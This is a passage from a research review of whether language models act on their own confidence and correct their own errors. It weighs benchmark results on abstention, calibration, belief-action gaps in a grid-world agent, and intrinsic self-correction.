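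Wang and colleagues also measured policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the break-even rule when it is applied to the model's own stated confidence. Consistency was high under small penalties, but this is weak evidence of control, because the rule then usually favors answering and the models nearly always answered anyway. On HLE with penalties of 10 or more, consistency ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode to 62% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini's average stated confidence was 85%, and a model that reports near certainty about many questions follows the rule by answering them, so its higher consistency does not show better control.

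### Separating poor control from poor monitoring

A model can score low under a heavy penalty because it does not act on its doubts or because it is overconfident. Wang and colleagues' results make it possible to roughly separate these two causes. The researchers applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence afterwards and calculated what the model would have scored. They divided all scores by 1 + λ so that large penalties would not dominate the averages.

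With penalties of 10 or more on HLE, GPT-5 mini scored −0.537. It would have scored −0.087 if it had followed its own stated confidence. The difference of 0.450 is a failure of control, since GPT-5 mini gave answers when its stated confidence was too low to make answering worthwhile. Never answering would have scored 0, so the remaining 0.087 is a failure of monitoring. GPT-5 mini claimed more than 90% confidence in answers that were wrong too often to justify it.

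The balance varies widely between models. The last column below shows how much of each model's loss the rule would have recovered, with loss measured against never answering.

| Model on HLE, penalties of 10 or more | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score from own decisions | Score from applying the rule | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.517 | −0.169 | 67% |
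| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.775 | −0.462 | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.537 | −0.087 | 84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.688 | −0.004 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 76% | 0.47 | −0.610 | −0.033 | 95% |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 94% | 0.82 | −0.790 | −0.369 | 53% |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than half of the loss would remain even if it always acted on its stated confidence. GPT-5 nano would recover 99% of its loss, which looks like an almost pure case of poor control. But a model that reported 70% confidence in every answer, right or wrong, would also recover its entire loss, because under the rule it would abstain every time. A large recovery therefore shows that a model answered despite its stated doubts, but not that those doubts distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

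The separation also hides some poor monitoring. If a model reports 67% confidence when its real chance of being correct is 15%, this error does no harm at a threshold of 91%, because the model should abstain at either confidence level. With a penalty of 1, the same error would lead it to answer when it should abstain.

Wang and colleagues write that models often "know" they might be wrong, but their HLE results only weakly support this. All ten models had calibration errors of at least 0.47, compared with 0.26 for Koriat and Goldsmith's students on deceptive questions. GPT-4.1 mini's average confidence was 91% and its calibration error was 0.84, which implies that only about 7% of its answers were right. Its confidence may have been somewhat lower on harder questions, but overall it was far higher than its accuracy.

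GPQA Diamond provides better evidence for their view, because several models were well calibrated on it. GPT-5 nano had a calibration error of 0.09 and an average confidence of 68%. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the rule in 0.5% of cases. It answered almost every question despite reporting confidence below the threshold, and scored −0.274 where the rule would have given it 0. GPT-5 mini, which was equally well calibrated, scored −0.181 instead of 0.007. However, following the rule would have scored almost no better than never answering, since the thresholds were above 90% and confidence in few answers was that high.

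The models made few mistakes on GSM8K, so abstaining could not help much. GPT-5 nano was underconfident on these problems, so the rule, which relies on the model's confidence, would have lowered its score slightly across all penalties, from 0.434 to 0.425.

Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that verbal confidence may not match any estimate the model uses internally, and that such an estimate could agree better with the model's decisions. A model that outputs "70%" and answers anyway may be failing to act on its doubt, or the number may never have reflected its doubt. RiskEval cannot separate these explanations because it has no second measure of confidence. The prompt also asks for the "best answer" before the confidence, so a model that does not reason first may have chosen to answer before it produces any number.

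### Telling models to use their confidence

Wang and colleagues tested whether the models failed to act on their confidence only because they had not been told to. They instructed the models to use their confidence when choosing between answering and abstaining, and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention rates and policy consistency barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a deep tendency to answer, which a simple instruction cannot override.

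That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5 mini. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) got this model to withhold answers selectively by prompting alone. Their prompt asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". With these payoffs, answering with confidence *c* is worthwhile when *c* − (1 − *c*) is above 0.4, which means when *c* is above 70%.

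The test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure subjects. When GPT-5 mini abstained, Zong and colleagues made it guess to check whether it had been right to abstain. The model withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. This is a withdraw delta of about 0.44, far above the 0.10 estimated for GPT-4o in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, though the questions and format were different. Of the answers GPT-5 mini gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 53% when it received no special instructions.

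Zong and colleagues also compared these decisions with those of a program that kept the same number of answers, choosing the ones with the highest verbal confidence. For GPT-5 mini, the program's delta was 0.48, only slightly better than the model's own 0.44, so the model made nearly full use of its stated confidence under this prompt. Zong and colleagues found that the announced reward for abstaining had the strongest effect of the parts they tested, whereas RiskEval kept that reward at zero and changed only the penalty for errors.

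If the prompt states the threshold, the model doesn't have to calculate it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposed prompts that do this and tested them on four frontier models. According to the summary of the results in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), all four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than it would have by never answering. The models showed some control, more than RiskEval found, but still too little for the stakes.

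#### Newer models

Lei, Yang and colleagues (October 2026) assembled 15,000 questions for *UtilityBench*, which tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Half the questions had answers, and the other half called for a refusal because they contained a false premise or left out necessary information. Each question had its own penalty for a mistake. Without any special prompt, the four models used to study the effects of prompting answered more than 70% of the questions. A hint about refusing reduced this considerably, but asking the models to consider each question's risk before answering had inconsistent effects.

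Lei and colleagues also tested whether verbal confidence contained information that the models' refusals did not. For five models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus, they ranked each model's responses in two ways: by verbal confidence, and only by whether the model had answered or refused. They then replaced more and more of the lowest-ranked responses with abstentions and averaged the resulting scores on a 100-point scale. Ranking by verbal confidence gave an average score 5.6 to 6.5 points higher without the hint and 2.9 to 4.3 points higher with it.

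This shows that the confidence numbers contain additional information, but not that the models failed to act on their confidence. A decision has only two values, so it cannot rank one answer above another. If a model answered exactly when its confidence was above 70%, its confidence could still improve the ranking by separating answers at 75% from those at 95%. Lei and colleagues did not collect verbal confidence from the GPT-5.6 models and could not see their internal probabilities.

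More reasoning did not reliably help models decide when to answer. When reasoning was switched from off to high, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on answerable questions rose from 61% to 77%, but the share of unanswerable questions it refused fell from 79% to 63%. Cao and colleagues report a related mismatch between a model's confidence and the effort it spends on reasoning.

### Giving the model the assessment

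A more direct way to test control separately from monitoring is to tell a model how likely it is to be right. If its behaviour still does not change, poor self-assessment cannot fully explain why it fails to act on doubt.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark by the independent researcher Jason Wang, tested 16 models released in 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and counted a domain as weak if the model scored below its own median there. He then gave the models 597 two-part tasks that each drew on two domains. In most versions of the test, the model could do a part itself, use a tool or pass it on for review. The confident failure rate is the share of weak-domain parts that a model attempted on its own and got wrong.

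This rate was 60.0% when the models received no information about their abilities, and 60.5% when they saw their own scores from the earlier test. Adding an instruction about how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. When an outside program used the scores to decide which parts to take away from the model, the rate fell to 14.3%.

The first two figures are the most relevant to control. Giving the models information about their own weaknesses did not by itself make them more careful. But a score for a whole domain is weak evidence about any particular question, and a model that is usually poor at spatial reasoning may reasonably attempt an easy spatial problem. The models improved after the instruction, which suggests they could use the information to some extent when told what it was for.

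The fall to 14.3% is much weaker evidence about the models, because any part the program takes away stops counting as a failure, regardless of who handles it next. Jason Wang also estimated the success rate of the whole system when the other solver was right about half the time. That rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%, a smaller gain. Technical failures left 28% of the data for these tasks missing. If all the missing responses count as wrong, confident failures fall by 56% from the first condition to the last, compared with 73% for complete data.

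Jason Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring, but his other results also show poor monitoring. On tasks that combined two domains, every model's average confidence was above 73%, while its accuracy was below 54%. His measure of self-knowledge is also doubtful, because it is the difference between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers normally, and neither is a judgment by the model about its own performance. A summary index built on this measure was negative for 13 of the 16 models, which he interprets to mean that they know better than they act. But by its formula, the index becomes more negative as a model fails less often, so a negative value cannot support that interpretation.

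Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) nevertheless adopt this interpretation in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*. They cite MIRROR as an example of monitoring without control, in Nelson and Narens's terms, and recommend adding a separate controller that can intervene when a monitor detects a problem.

Moon ran a more exact version of the test. He showed models an answer they had previously given, along with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." He then stated a threshold and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. At 70%, a model that follows the rule gives the answer when the threshold is 50% and withholds it when the threshold is 90%. Because the probability is supplied, the model only has to compare two numbers and does not have to assess itself.

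The main test used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Tulu and SmolLM families. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. When they answered questions without being given a probability, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not make them abstain more on average under either of two prompt formats.

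The test does not remove self-assessment completely. The Tulu and SmolLM models' decisions depended about as much on their own assessment of the answer as on the stated probability. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the problem in the abstract, the average rose to 0.18, so seeing an actual answer seems to make the models less likely to apply the rule.

Two larger models in the study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better at comparing the numbers, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention on their own answers by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points. They could partly apply a threshold to a probability they were given, but hardly did so with their own answers. They may have had no usable estimate of their own, or they may have had one and not used it. All the models Moon tested are much smaller than the leading ones, and in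 three families the larger model responded more to the threshold.

### Comparison with people

People also fail to act on what they know about their own performance. Petrova, Burden and Wynne's *MetaLoop*, a 2026 benchmark from the research company Prolific, gave the same seven tasks to 12 frontier models and 460 people. The tasks cover judging one's own uncertainty, acting on it by abstaining or changing strategy, and learning from feedback. More accurate models were not better at these skills, and often approved their own errors. Most models gave useful confidence estimates but did not act on them appropriately, and only one combined good calibration with rational bets.

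Petrova and colleagues found that people and models made different errors. People were loss-averse, meaning they gave more weight to a possible loss than to an equal gain. A loss-averse person who is 70% sure might refuse an even bet, although accepting would gain 0.4 of the stake on average. The models were overconfident and took bets they should have refused. People's one clear advantage was noticing when a question needed clarification.

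Overconfidence is a fault of monitoring, though. A model that wrongly believes it is 95% sure is acting consistently when it bets heavily, so its losses are not evidence that it ignored its doubts. Bets show a failure of control only if they are too large for the confidence the model reported. As of December 2026, Prolific has published a summary of the findings but not yet the full paper. The summary does not name the models or give results for each task, so the size of the gap between confidence and betting is still unknown.

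### Beliefs and actions in a grid world

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies a similar mismatch in an agent, a model that acts step by step in an environment. It concerns beliefs about the environment, such as where a wall is, rather than beliefs about whether the model's own answers are right, so it bears on metacognitive monitoring only by analogy. It is useful here because it looks inside a model for information that the model has but may not use.

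The agent was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model from 2025. It received a small maze drawn in text and had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, moving left, right, up or down at each step. Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 of these decisions. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to estimate the model's beliefs about where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible situation.

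The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded beliefs, minus the expected value of the move the model made. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the agent is in a cell where moving up is worth 2, and a 20% chance that it is in a cell where moving up is worth 0. Moving left is worth 1 in either cell. Moving up then has an expected value of 1.6, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.6.

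When Okcu and colleagues forced the model to choose without reasoning, the average gap between its moves and its decoded beliefs was 0.467. After reasoning, the gap fell to 0.268, but the decoded beliefs became less precise. In situations absent from the probes' training data, the probes identified the agent's exact location 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterwards.

These figures depend on how well the researchers inferred the model's values. Their value estimates correctly predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model was trying to achieve.

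Some of the other evidence does not depend on these estimates. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model moved into a wall even though it correctly reported, in a separate query, that the wall blocked its chosen direction. They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. The preference changed 682 times, but the accuracy of the model's reports about the maze changed in only 14 of those cases. In 66 cases, the model switched from a good move to a bad one while all six of its reports about the current situation remained correct.

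The researchers then tried to change the model's choice. When they added a sentence declaring its second-choice move correct, the model switched to that move every time if the move it would eventually have made had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Changing the model's activations was much less effective. The researchers chose activations that predicted how settled the model was on a move, and added a direction associated with a particular move. The model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than when they added a random direction. Okcu and colleagues caution that other changes to the activations might have worked, so the model may still have been using the information there.

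## The view that models mainly fail to notice their errors

Some researchers think that models leave mistakes uncorrected mainly because they rarely notice them, and that models could fix many of these mistakes if something pointed them out. On this view, the weak part is monitoring, and control would mostly work with better information. The failure in RiskEval was different, because models there reported doubts but answered anyway.

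Most of the evidence comes from studies of intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer with no outside feedback, tool or answer key. To do this well, the model has to judge whether the answer is wrong, find the mistake and replace it with something better, while leaving correct answers unchanged. Researchers have tried to find where this process fails by doing some of these steps for the model.

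### Gains that came from answer keys

By 2023 several groups had reported large gains from asking models to review and redo their answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced some of the best-known gains to experimenters using the answer key to stop the revision once an answer was right. Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the key, allowing up to two rounds of review. The table gives results for GSM8K and for CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

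| Model and test (2023) | First answer | After review with the key | After two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

When an answer key determines which answers the model revises, right answers stay unchanged and wrong ones get another try. This can raise the score substantially even if the model doesn't review its reasoning. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, and GPT-3.5 missed 24.2% of the questions. Guessing among the four remaining options would find the right one within two tries half the time, which would bring the score to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% with the key.

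Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The collapse on CommonSenseQA may be partly due to the request itself, since Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushes the model towards another option. They also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo, telling it that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Its GSM8K score then fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two rounds, or three questions out of 200. For the better models of 2023, it is therefore clearer that reviewing their answers didn't help than that it did harm.

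Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed work published up to May 2024 and reached a similar conclusion. Models could improve their answers when they received reliable feedback, but prompted models could rarely produce such feedback about their own work. Some apparent successes depended on answer keys. In others, the researchers had used a poor prompt for the first answer and a better one for the revision. Huang and colleagues had tested a clearer first prompt on a task of writing a sentence that contains given words. The model scored 81.8% before revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

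The exceptions in the survey were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model that has listed politicians born in New York can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues also found that large-scale training helped, and methods such as SCoRe have since taken this approach.

### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*, tested finding mistakes separately from correcting them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them, and recorded where the first mistake, if any, occurred in each. People without special expertise annotated four of the five kinds and agreed almost perfectly. The best of the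 five models tested, GPT-4, named the right step or correctly reported no mistake in 52.9% of cases.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it was located, the researchers cut its solution just before the faulty step, had it write a different step there, and let it finish. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they cut at a random step. On each task, knowing the location led to 1.7 to 3.5 times as many corrections. The researchers also simulated imperfect detectors and found that, on most tasks, the gains outweighed the losses once the detector correctly located about 60% to 70% of the mistakes, a level GPT-4 did not reach.

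This is good evidence that knowing where a mistake is helps, but PaLM 2 never diagnosed its mistake. It only rewrote one step, so "correcting" here is closer to trying again at the right place. Four of the five models were also checking PaLM 2's work instead of their own, and PaLM 2 itself located at most 25% of the mistakes.

The more recent *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) improves on this, reporting gains of 15% to 31% when models write their reasoning as separate thoughts and return to the last sound one. For that result, the models still relied on an oracle, a checker with access to the right answer, to decide which solutions needed correcting.

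### Counting what revision gains and loses

Revision changes accuracy only when a wrong answer becomes right or a right one becomes wrong. With both counted as shares of all questions:

change in accuracy = (wrong → right) − (right → wrong)

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, rewrites this using the starting accuracy *a*, the recovery rate *r* (the share of wrong answers that revision repairs) and the harm rate *h* (the share of right answers that it spoils):

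change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

The more accurate a model's first answers are, the more it needs to recognise which ones to leave alone when revising. When Llama 3.1 70B revised its answers on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones. But it had started with 2,921 right answers and 349 wrong ones, so it corrected 122 and spoiled 159.

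Zhang tested 29 open models, though not every model on every task. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. With more forceful instructions to switch answers, models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

The formula still mixes noticing with repairing. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate them for a system that reconsiders only some of its answers:

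change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *t* × *r* − *a* × *f* × *d*

Here *t* is the chance that the system reconsiders a wrong answer, and *f* is the chance that it reconsiders a right one. The recovery rate *r* and the damage rate *d* now apply only to answers that it reconsiders. On the view that noticing is the main weakness, the main problem is that *t* is too close to *f*. If they are equal, the system selects answers to revise without regard to whether they are right, as system B did when it withdrew answers.

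Some measured gains occur without the model noticing or repairing an error. If a model runs out of space before it states an answer, the grading program marks the question wrong, so stating the same answer on a second attempt looks like a correction. Chen and colleagues tested several Qwen3.5 models, Gemma 4 12B and two much larger models. Where the grading program could not read a substantial share of the first answers, the score changed more because answers became readable or unreadable than because models switched from one readable answer to another.

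This makes the largest GSM8K gain in Zhang's study hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the 17.4% baseline is suspiciously low for a model that usually solves most of these problems.

### Larger gains where answers are easy to check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (June 2026), Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues reported clear gains on some tasks. One was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only takes going through the clauses. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table compares one of their best results with one of their worst.

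| | Mistral Large on SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting accuracy | 34.6% | 35.0% |
| Wrong → right, share of all questions | 32.5% | 12.75% |
| Right → wrong, share of all questions | 2.1% | 13.25% |
| Change in accuracy | +30.4 points | −0.5 points |
| Recovery rate | 50% | 20% |
| Harm rate | 6% | 38% |

The two models started from almost the same accuracy, so the difference comes from how often they made right answers wrong and wrong answers right. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed many answers on BBEH, but it made right answers wrong at nearly twice the rate at which it corrected wrong ones. On SAT, it corrected about three-quarters of its wrong answers and kept all of its right ones. The task therefore seems to matter more here than the model.

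Stav and colleagues tested this more broadly by having GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate how easy it is to check an answer in each of BBEH's 23 subtasks. Revision tended to produce larger average gains on subtasks rated easier to check (rank correlation ρ = 0.65). This supports the view that noticing errors is the main difficulty, because easier checking helps a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones but does not make the question easier to solve. If models usually knew which answers were wrong but failed to change them, easier checking should make little difference.

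For individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Gains also rose with the amount of reasoning a subtask needs (correlation 0.54). The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had rated harder to check than average.

Some of the gains may also come simply from longer reasoning on the second attempt, which could solve more problems even if the model noticed nothing wrong with its first answer. For BBEH's open-ended questions, the first prompt asked for a precise short answer, while the later prompts asked for a critique and fresh reasoning. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt of the same length, so their results cannot rule out this explanation.

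### Confidence at the moment of error

These experiments compare a finished answer with its revision. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ* (Theron, 2026) instead examines what models report at the step where they go wrong. It tested four open models released in 2024: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters). The models made 15,200 attempts at problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. After each step, the model stated its confidence in that step and its confidence that all the steps so far were right.

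Theron kept only problems that a model solved on some attempts and failed on others, so the model was capable of avoiding the mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first error in each solution without seeing the confidence figures. Theron checked 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on 28. The process left 2,017 solutions with an error.

At the step with the first error, every model's average confidence was above 95%, both in that step and in the solution so far. Llama's confidence in the solution so far dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors. For every other model, a drop that large occurred at no more than 1.6% of errors.

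The AUROCs for telling sound steps from faulty ones ranged from 0.500 to 0.561, close to guessing. Theron calculated them by comparing steps at the same position in their solutions. The analysis counts every step from the first error onwards as off track, and such steps come late, so without this matching a program that looked only at the step number would have scored about 0.7.

#### Inserting doubt

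Theron then tested control separately by cutting off faulty solutions just after the first error, replacing the model's own confidence figures with new ones, and letting the model continue. Both figures were 95% in one version and 10% in the other. The two versions differed only in these numbers, so a difference in results cannot come from the interruption itself. Theron did the same with sound solutions to see how much harm a false alarm would do.

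| Model | Confidence in the solution so far at the first error | AUROC | Faulty solutions corrected: 95% tag → 10% tag | Sound solutions that stayed right: 95% tag → 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 0.537 | 21.2% → 27.5% | 92.6% → 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 0.561 | 10.6% → 20.8% | 81.8% → 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.2% | 0.525 | 4.7% → 8.4% | 69.7% → 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 0.500 | 2.0% → 24.5% | 93.8% → 75.7% |

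The low tags raised correction by 3.7 to 22.5 points. The models therefore respond to stated low confidence, even though they almost never produce it themselves at the right moment. This is direct evidence that changing a stated confidence changes what a model does next, although an experimenter inserted the tags and they did not express the model's own assessment.

The effect was usually larger when the prompt also told the models to re-examine their work whenever their confidence in the solution so far fell below 50%. With this instruction and a 10% tag, Llama corrected 32.5% of the faulty solutions, but only 53.4% of its correct solutions stayed correct, compared with 76.2% under the 95% tag.

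The tag made the models reconsider sound reasoning about as often as faulty reasoning. Theron searched the continuations for words such as "wait" and "recalculate" as signs that the model was rechecking its work. Under the instruction and the 10% tag, these words appeared in 92.3% of Llama's continuations from faulty solutions and 91.7% of those from sound ones. For Phi-4, both figures were 83.5%. In the formula from Chen and colleagues, *t* and *f* were practically equal.

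#### How precise an error detector must be

Suppose an outside program reads each step and inserts a 10% tag whenever it suspects an error. Its precision π is the share of its alarms that fall on real errors. Let *B* be the benefit of a tag on a faulty solution and *C* its cost on a sound one, both in percentage points. The average change per alarm is then

π*B* − (1 − π)*C*

which is above zero when

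π > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

For Llama with the instruction to re-examine, *B* is 32.5 − 16.6 = 15.9 and *C* is 76.2 − 53.4 = 22.8, so the break-even precision is 22.8/38.7, or about 59%. *B* and *C* have to come from the same model under the same prompt, so it would be a mistake to weigh the study's largest gain without the instruction, Phi-4's 22.5 points, against Llama's 22.8-point loss. With the instruction, the break-even precision is 28% for Qwen, 81% for Mistral and 21% for Phi-4, though Phi-4's figure is based on only 18 sound solutions.

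A precision of 59% is harder to reach than it seems because most steps are sound. Suppose one step in ten contains a first error, and the detector catches 70% of these errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound steps. In 1,000 steps it raises 70 true alarms and 45 false ones, a precision of 61%, just above the 59% that Llama needs. If it raises false alarms on 10% of sound steps, precision falls to 44%, and the tags do more harm than good.

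Llama's own confidence would be a much worse error detector. It dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of errors, but also at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. If one step in ten were wrong, only about 19% of the drops would occur at errors.

False alarms also accumulate over a long solution. Theron calculates that a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 22.6% chance of interrupting at least one of five correct steps, and treats this as a 22.6-point loss in accuracy. That overstates the loss, because many solutions still reach the right answer after a false alarm. If each false alarm lowered accuracy by 22.8 points, as it did for Llama, the loss would be about five or six points.

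#### Noticing is not the only weakness

Telling the models which step contained an error raised their correction rate to 43% at most, even though they often solved the same problems. Across all attempts at the selected problems, Qwen was right about 61% of the time, Llama 55%, Mistral 42% and Phi-4 60%.

Starting over would therefore probably work better than continuing from a flagged error. The comparison is rough because harder problems produce more of the faulty solutions, but the gap is large, at 55% against at most 35% for Llama. A system that located the error might do best to discard the solution, so better detection alone would not give the models good self-correction.

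Theron's evidence that the models failed to notice their errors also depends on confidence ratings they wrote while solving the problem. The study did not examine log-probability confidence, which in GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones much better than verbal confidence did. It also did not ask the models to judge their own partial solutions in a new conversation. The models may have had some internal sign of trouble that their written ratings didn't reflect, or they may have been unable to judge a step while committed to continuing from it.

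### Mistakes that models recognise from someone else

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models overlook mistakes they can recognise. It placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished reply. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's reply. Adding "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of this gap. Because the mistake was the same in both places, the models must have known enough to correct many of the mistakes they left uncorrected.

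But someone else had written most of these mistakes. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author helped little with natural mistakes. The models may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest.

### Correcting without noticing

If failure to notice errors is the main obstacle to self-correction, models that recognise more of their mistakes should also correct more of them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that they did not. The study gave each model 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and collected its wrong solutions. In one prompt, the model had to say whether its solution was correct, and in another, it had to verify the solution and correct any errors. A further test allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving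 again.

| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as incorrect | Corrected in one attempt | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of its wrong solutions as incorrect and corrected 43, so it corrected at least 28 that it had not recognised. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 and corrected 45, so it failed to correct at least 92 that it had recognised.

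When asked to verify its work, a model can correct a mistake without recognising it, by solving the problem again and sometimes getting the right answer. Li's figures for repeated rounds fit this explanation fairly well for two of the models. If every round corrected 29.1% of Claude's remaining mistakes, three rounds would correct 1 − 0.709³, or 64%, close to the 60.8% that Li measured. The same calculation gives 61% for GPT-3.5, compared with a measured 68%. For DeepSeek it gives 42%, about twice the measured figure, so its mistakes were more persistent.

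Solving a problem again does not by itself raise expected accuracy. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each of two independent attempts, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − *p*)*p* and from right to wrong with probability *p*(1 − *p*). These are equal, so the second attempt is expected to introduce as many errors as it fixes. To improve, the model must solve better the second time or have some way to choose between its answers.

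Majority voting can improve accuracy without judging any single answer. Huang and colleagues found that a vote among nine GPT-3.5 solutions scored 88.2% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single solution. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another scored 83.0%, also with nine responses.

Li's study tested recognition and correction only on wrong solutions. It did not measure how often the models would have made right answers wrong, so it does not show whether they would have gained overall. A model that called every solution incorrect would score 100% for recognition, so GPT-3.5's 81.5% might reflect a tendency to call solutions incorrect more than an ability to tell wrong from right. GPT-3.5 had 332 right solutions, and making 14% of them wrong would have cancelled its 45 corrections. DeepSeek had 470, and making five of them wrong would have cancelled its gain.

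The recognition figures may also be too low. Li's prompt required a verdict before an explanation, while the correction prompt let the model check each step first. Claude 3 Haiku may have noticed some mistakes during correction that it missed when it had to give an immediate verdict.

Li also concludes that stronger models correct fewer of their mistakes, but this conclusion depends on DeepSeek correcting only five of 30 errors. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of the other two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024 or earlier. The results still show that correcting an error is poor evidence that a model noticed it, which weakens any argument about monitoring that relies on revised answers alone.

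### Models trained to reason at length

Reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they may find and fix mistakes as they go. If they do, a test that asks them to revise their final answer would miss most of their self-correction.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, looked for such corrections in the reasoning of eight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of mathematics problems. They identified where each model first reached a possible answer and examined the reasoning that followed. More than 90% of the later passages left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. This further reasoning made up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

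*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less self-correction. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its work after answering, it corrected only five failed answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and made three correct answers wrong.

A model should leave a correct answer unchanged, so the 90% figure is not a failure rate. More importantly, Kang and colleagues counted only changes made after a complete candidate answer. If a model notices a wrong step and fixes it before giving an answer, their method counts the correction as part of a successful first try.

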